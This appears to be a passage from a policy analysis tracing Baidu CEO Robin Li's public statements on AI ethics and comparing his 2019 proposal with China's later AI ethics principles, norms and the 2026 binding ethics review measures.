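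In May 2023, Li warned against stagnation and said that large AI models would create jobs, not reduce them. In June, he called for legal frameworks and for mechanisms for "experimentation, adaptation and course correction", according to China Daily. The two positions are compatible if he wanted rules that let companies try things and fix problems later. That approach suits errors that companies can reverse, but is much riskier for severe ones.

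In February 2025, Li told an audience in Dubai that "innovation can't be planned" and that governments should foster an environment that helps it, as Fortune (2025) reported. A month later he published an article, *紧抓AI智能体爆发元年机遇 推动新质生产力加快发展* ("Seize the breakout year for AI agents and speed up new productive forces"), on the website of People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper. He wrote that Baidu's most basic ethical principle was that AI should help people grow, "not surpass or replace" them. Yet he also predicted that people would have AI of superhuman intelligence, including brilliant AI lawyers, doctors and teachers. In 2019 he had said that AI would never surpass humans, so he had clearly changed his mind about what it could do. He did not explain how the principle was compatible with the prediction. He also asked the government to let more driverless taxis into city centres,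 as long as they remained safe and controllable.

Li's next article for People's Daily, published in English by Global Times as *Internalize AI capabilities to accelerate the development of new quality productive forces* (2025), appeared in November 2025. It urged companies to build AI into all their operations and did not discuss ethics. But in a TIME interview published in January 2026, Li acknowledged concerns about lost jobs and energy use, according to the abstract of *Baidu's Robin Li on China's Push to Diffuse AI Throughout Society* (Campbell, 2026). He also contrasted China's interest in applications with what he saw as an American race to build artificial general intelligence.

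At Baidu's developer conference in May 2026, Li gave a keynote on "self-evolution", which he called a defining theme of the AI era (TechNode, 2026). He proposed "daily active agents" as the main measure of success, in place of the amount of text and other data that models process (Caixin, *Baidu CEO Says AI Agents Will Be the Measure of AI Success*, 2026). This would measure how widely people use AI agents but not whether the agents are safe or help people grow.

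## How China's later AI ethics rules compare with the proposal

Chinese ministries and expert bodies issued a series of documents on AI ethics from 2019 to 2026. The most important for this comparison are the 2019 Governance Principles, the 2021 Ethical Norms and the 2026 Review Measures. The first two are advisory, while the Review Measures are binding and let a committee stop a project. These documents cover most of what Li asked for and sometimes go further, but there is little evidence that his proposal caused any of them.

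### The 2019 Governance Principles

The national expert committee on AI governance, which the science ministry had set up, published its eight principles on 17 June 2019, fourteen weeks after Li's speech. The principles have official backing but no legal force or penalties. In DigiChina's translation, they are harmony and friendliness, fairness and justice, inclusivity and sharing, respect for privacy, safety and controllability, shared responsibility, open collaboration, and agile governance. "Agile" here means looking for and dealing with risks as the technology develops.

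Li had asked for principles on security, privacy and fairness, and the committee wrote one on each. It was more specific than Li on privacy, calling for people to have a right to know and to choose, and a way to withdraw permission to use their data. It also opposed data and platform monopolies, which Li had not mentioned. It called for clear responsibilities for developers, users and beneficiaries, but did not say how to divide them.

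The committee followed Li's other requests less closely. It asked everyone involved in AI to exercise self-discipline and gave leading companies no special role. Like Li, it supported international dialogue and a "broad consensus", but it also called for full respect for each country's practices. It wanted to prohibit abuse and malicious use of AI but did not name any research that should be off limits.

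Li had suggested that China contribute the traditional idea of putting people first, but the most distinctive idea in the committee's Principles was harmony between humans and machines. Danit Gal, a technology adviser to a United Nations panel, wrote in an essay for Nesta, a British research foundation, that this vision was unique among the world's human-centred principles. In *China issues 8 principles for AI governance* (Liu, 2019), committee member Zeng Yi said that many companies were taking human-centric approaches, but China wanted to promote harmony between people and ecology.

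### The 2021 Ethical Norms

The same committee issued the 2021 Ethical Norms on 25 September 2021. They are also voluntary, and the science ministry introduced them as ethical guidance for people and organisations working with AI. The six basic requirements are to improve human well-being, promote fairness, protect privacy and security, keep AI controllable and trustworthy, strengthen responsibility, and improve ethical literacy. The 18 specific requirements fall into four groups:

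- Management (five): govern in an agile way, lead by example, use power properly, guard against risks, and be inclusive and open.
- Research and development (four): exercise self-discipline, improve data quality, make systems safer and more transparent, and avoid bias.
- Supply (four): respect market rules, control quality, protect users' rights, and prepare for emergencies.
- Use (five): use AI in good faith, avoid misuse, refrain from illegal use, report problems, and learn to use AI well.

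Some of these provisions are concrete enough for a company to act on. Suppliers should tell users when a product contains AI, label its limits and offer a simple way to opt out. People should be able to stop an AI system at any time. The Norms also make humans ultimately responsible, which partly answers Li's question about how to divide responsibility between people and machines but doesn't settle which people or companies are responsible.

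The Norms are the kind of guidelines Li had requested. Under the Norms, developers should review their own work and avoid research that violates ethics, but the committee again did not list forbidden subjects. The requirement to lead by example resembles Li's request about leading companies, but it applies to management, which the committee defined as planning, policy, standards, resources and supervision. It is therefore aimed more at officials than at companies like Baidu.

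The committee's chairman, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, explained the purpose of the Norms in an interview published by the university's Schwarzman College. Xue said that if developers ignore small problems, these can grow until all of society opposes a technology and it cannot develop further. Li had similarly argued that attention to ethics would bring more benefits from AI.

### From advice to ethics review

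China's binding rules on AI ethics developed through general science policy. In March 2022 the general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued the *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics*. The opinions made universities, laboratories and other institutions mainly responsible for reviewing their own research and singled out AI as a field needing particular scrutiny, according to the introduction to a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. In September 2023 ten departments issued trial measures that set out review procedures for all fields of science.

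An amendment to the national Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to improving ethical norms for AI but does not say what those norms should be.

### The 2026 Review Measures

The 2026 Review Measures apply this system to AI in detail. Ten departments issued them on 20 March 2026, with immediate effect, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology announced them on 3 April, according to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026). The measures are trial rules but are binding. They set no fines of their own, so violators face penalties under existing laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress.

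The Measures cover AI research and development in China that may create ethical risks for human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. Universities, research institutes, medical institutions and companies are responsible for reviewing their own projects. Under the 2023 measures, those whose research touches ethically sensitive areas must set up an AI ethics committee. An organisation without a capable committee can send its projects to an outside service centre. A committee must include experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law, and at least five members must attend a normal review meeting.

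The head of a project applies with a plan that explains the algorithms, data sources, funding and intended users, together with a risk assessment and an emergency plan. The committee then examines six matters:

- Well-being: whether the project has scientific and social value, and whether its benefits justify its risks.
- Fairness: whether the training data and design are reasonable and guard against discrimination and the exploitation of people by algorithms.
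- Control: whether the system works reliably in unusual conditions and lets users intervene.
- Transparency: whether the developers disclose its purpose, logic and risks.
- Accountability: whether logs make it possible to trace what happened at each stage.
- Privacy: whether personal data are well protected.

The committee has 30 calendar days from accepting the application to approve the project, require changes and a new review, or refuse it. It can extend the deadline in complex cases. An applicant who disagrees has three working days to appeal. After approval, the committee normally checks the project at least every 12 months and can suspend or end it. Two members can review a project whose risks are no greater than those of daily life. Emergency reviews should normally take no more than 72 hours.

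Three kinds of project also need review by outside experts, according to the industry ministry's explanation of the Measures:

- systems combining humans and machines that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health
- models, applications and systems that can mobilise public opinion or guide social attitudes
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations with risks to safety or health

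The organisation's own committee reviews such a project first. Provincial authorities then assemble a group of experts, or the relevant ministry does for central state-owned companies and institutions. The experts have 30 days to check the committee's opinion, and the committee must base its final decision on the experts' opinion. These projects normally have follow-up checks at least every six months. A project can skip the expert review if it needs registration or approval under China's rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media or generative AI, and that process covers ethics.

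The list seems to cover two areas where Li wanted companies to set an example. Driverless taxis fit the third kind of project, and many news feeds fit the second, although the exception may apply to the feeds. Baidu could therefore face more outside scrutiny than Li requested.

Li asked for "evaluation and guidance" (评估和指导) on ethical issues, according to Xinhua's Chinese report of his speech, reprinted by Zhengzhou University of Light Industry. The Measures specify who evaluates a project and what happens after a bad result, which Li did not.

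Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, a newsletter analysis with an English translation, compares the continuing checks to the regulation of medicines. The comparison is too generous for most projects, because the developer's own organisation appoints the committee that judges them. The Measures require organisations to protect their committee's independence, register it on a national platform and report on its work every year. But they do not require committees to publish their decisions, so outsiders will struggle to tell how strict the reviews are.

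### Other documents in 2026

In May 2026 the industry ministry began a pilot programme in provincial-level regions that contain national AI pilot zones. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reports that the programme is meant to help organisations set up committees and to turn experience from reviews into technical standards. Starting a pilot after issuing the rules suggests that officials did not expect organisations to be ready for them.

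The July 2026 action plan on international AI ethics comes closest to Li's request that China take an active part in setting global rules. According to Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026), the plan follows the framework of the Pact for the Future, a United Nations agreement. In it, China asks countries to manage ethical risks according to their own conditions.

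On 30 November 2026 the science ministry issued guidelines for developers of intelligent robots. Developers should mark robots clearly as robots, let people interrupt them, and prevent robots for children or elderly people from manipulating their users' emotions, according to Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026).

### Li's requests and the documents

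| Li's request | 2019 Governance Principles | 2021 Ethical Norms | 2026 Review Measures | Closest other document |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government-led research and top-level design | Partly: a ministry's expert committee wrote them | Partly: same committee | Yes: ten departments run the system | 2022 opinions |
| Principles, guidelines and evaluation | Principles only | Principles and guidelines, with self-review | Evaluation, with power to refuse | 2023 measures |
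| Leading companies set an example | No special role | Mainly for those who manage AI | Duties for organisations of all sizes | Beijing AI Principles |
| Active part in global principles | General support | General support | Support for international standards | July 2026 action plan |
| Early identification of forbidden zones | Only malicious use | Unethical research, with no list | Refusal case by case | None |

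The later rules match Li's proposal most closely on principles and evaluation, and least closely on forbidden zones, because they list risky projects for expert review but do not ban them. None of the three main documents mentions AI weapons, the example that led Li to favour forbidding some research.

Another difference is that Li looked to leading companies, while the Review Measures also place duties on small firms and offer them help. But Chinese officials kept Li's balance between ethics and industry, devoting a chapter of the Measures to standards, training and support for innovation.

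### When the expert committee began and who sat on it

The expert committee would be good evidence of Li's influence if the government had created it in response to his proposal, but sources differ on the date. Liu gives February 2019, before Li announced his proposal on 3 March. DigiChina, citing Xue, says the science ministry established the committee in March.

A meeting in February may explain the difference. CSET records that the 2017 AI plan's implementation office, which represents 15 ministries and commissions, held its annual work conference on 15 February 2019. Officials could have decided on the committee there and convened it in March, though CSET does not report such a decision. The ministry probably planned the committee before Li spoke, even if it made the final decision in March.

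None of its seven members came from Baidu. They were Xue, four other academics (Li Renhan, Huang Tiejun, Gao Qiqi and Zeng Yi) and two company executives, Zhou Bowen of the online retailer JD.com and Yin Qi of the face-recognition company Megvii.

The committee listened to outsiders. Zhang (2019), in *New principles in place for future AI growth*, reports rounds of consultation and public suggestions, and the investor Kai-Fu Lee reportedly sent written recommendations to the committee's first meeting. Baidu may have commented too, but there is no record of this in published accounts of the drafting.

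Baidu had two other routes to the people who wrote the rules. In November 2017, the science ministry set up an advisory committee on AI, whose 27 members included Xue and Wang Haifeng, a senior Baidu executive. Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent also endorsed the Beijing AI Principles of late May 2019 (sources give either 25 or 28 May), according to TechNode (2019). Zeng led the drafting of those principles and was also a member of the national committee, which published very similar principles three weeks later. Baidu could have had some influence by either route, but neither depended on Li's CPPCC proposal.

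### Whether the proposal influenced the rules

One argument that Li's proposal had influence is that the committee published its principles three months after he asked for faster work, and about 18 months before the 2017 AI plan's deadline. However, the more detailed Ethical Norms came nine months after that deadline, so the work as a whole was not especially fast.

The wording is also similar. Li and the committee both wanted AI to be safe and controllable, respect privacy and treat people fairly, and both wanted a broad international consensus. The industry ministry calls the 2022 opinions "top-level design", a phrase Li had used. But this was already standard policy language. The 2017 plan promised the "safe, reliable and controllable development of AI", as quoted in *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, a study by MERICS, a German research institute on China.

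Much of the other wording that the later rules share with Li's proposal was common internationally, which makes it weaker evidence that he influenced them. Gal found that the Beijing AI Principles and the national principles were both in line with those of other countries. Geopolitechs likewise describes the 2026 review criteria as broadly similar to Western frameworks such as the EU's AI Act. The unusual idea in the 2019 Governance Principles, harmony with machines, was not Li's.

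Li's proposal received no official credit. The Ethical Norms name the 2017 plan and the 2019 Governance Principles as their basis, while the Review Measures cite the law on scientific progress, the 2022 opinions and the 2023 measures. This is only weak evidence against Li's influence, because regulations seldom credit individual proposals. The CPPCC also left AI ethics out of its list of successful proposals from 2019, which is stronger evidence because it had every reason to claim a success.

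Others in China were also calling for work on AI ethics. MERICS notes that in 2018 President Xi Jinping called for laws, ethics and institutions to ensure the "healthy development" of AI. His call would have carried far more weight with ministries than a CPPCC proposal. In the same year, a state electronics standards institute recommended ethical considerations for AI. According to Xinhua's *China addresses building ethical AI* (2019), the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence appointed Chen Xiaoping in 2018 to set up its ethics committee. In July 2019 the government announced a plan for a national ethics committee for all of science and technology. That August, China Daily's *Ethics body set to improve oversight of tech* (2019) quoted the medical ethics expert Zhai Xiaomei as saying there had "long been calls" for such a body.

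The science minister, Wang Zhigang, made similar points during the Two Sessions. On 8 March, two days before Li's speech, Wang promised more research towards new AI laws and wider cooperation with other countries on ethics (Zhang, 2019, *Expanded intl cooperation on AI research coming*). On 11 March he said that AI in China was developing ahead of morals and law (Xia, 2019, *Tech minister*). Li had already told reporters about his proposal by then, so Wang may have known of it. But Wang's ministry had been responsible for the 2017 plan for more than a year and a half, so the simpler explanation is that he was describing its existing work.

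MERICS argues that ministries, companies, academics and the public all shape AI ethics policy in China, which is not driven entirely from the top. It cites the Baidu and Tencent proposals as examples of companies taking part, but credits neither with any particular rule. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China’s AI Regulations*, lists "corporate thought leadership" among the influences on the binding AI regulations of 2021 and 2022, along with face-swapping apps and investigative journalism. It is therefore plausible that companies like Baidu influence China's AI rules.

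Gal's account is less favourable to Li. She describes the Baidu and Tencent proposals as part of companies' efforts to "align with the developing AI ethics discussions", which implies that the companies were following a debate already under way. She also points to an earlier source for ethics review of AI, the draft industry pledge of May 2019. Its provisions for companies to carry out such reviews and build up supervision of the industry were more specific than anything in Li's proposal. A think tank under the industry ministry led the drafting, and Baidu was a vice-chair of the alliance that released the pledge.

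Other accounts start from the 2017 plan. *Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China* presents the expert committee and its principles as following the plan, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute traces China's ethical principles to the plan's aim of leading the world in AI norms. The plan is the better explanation, because the work was already required under it. Li's speech may have drawn more attention to the subject and made it easier for officials to say that industry wanted rules, but the government would probably have issued much the same documents without it.
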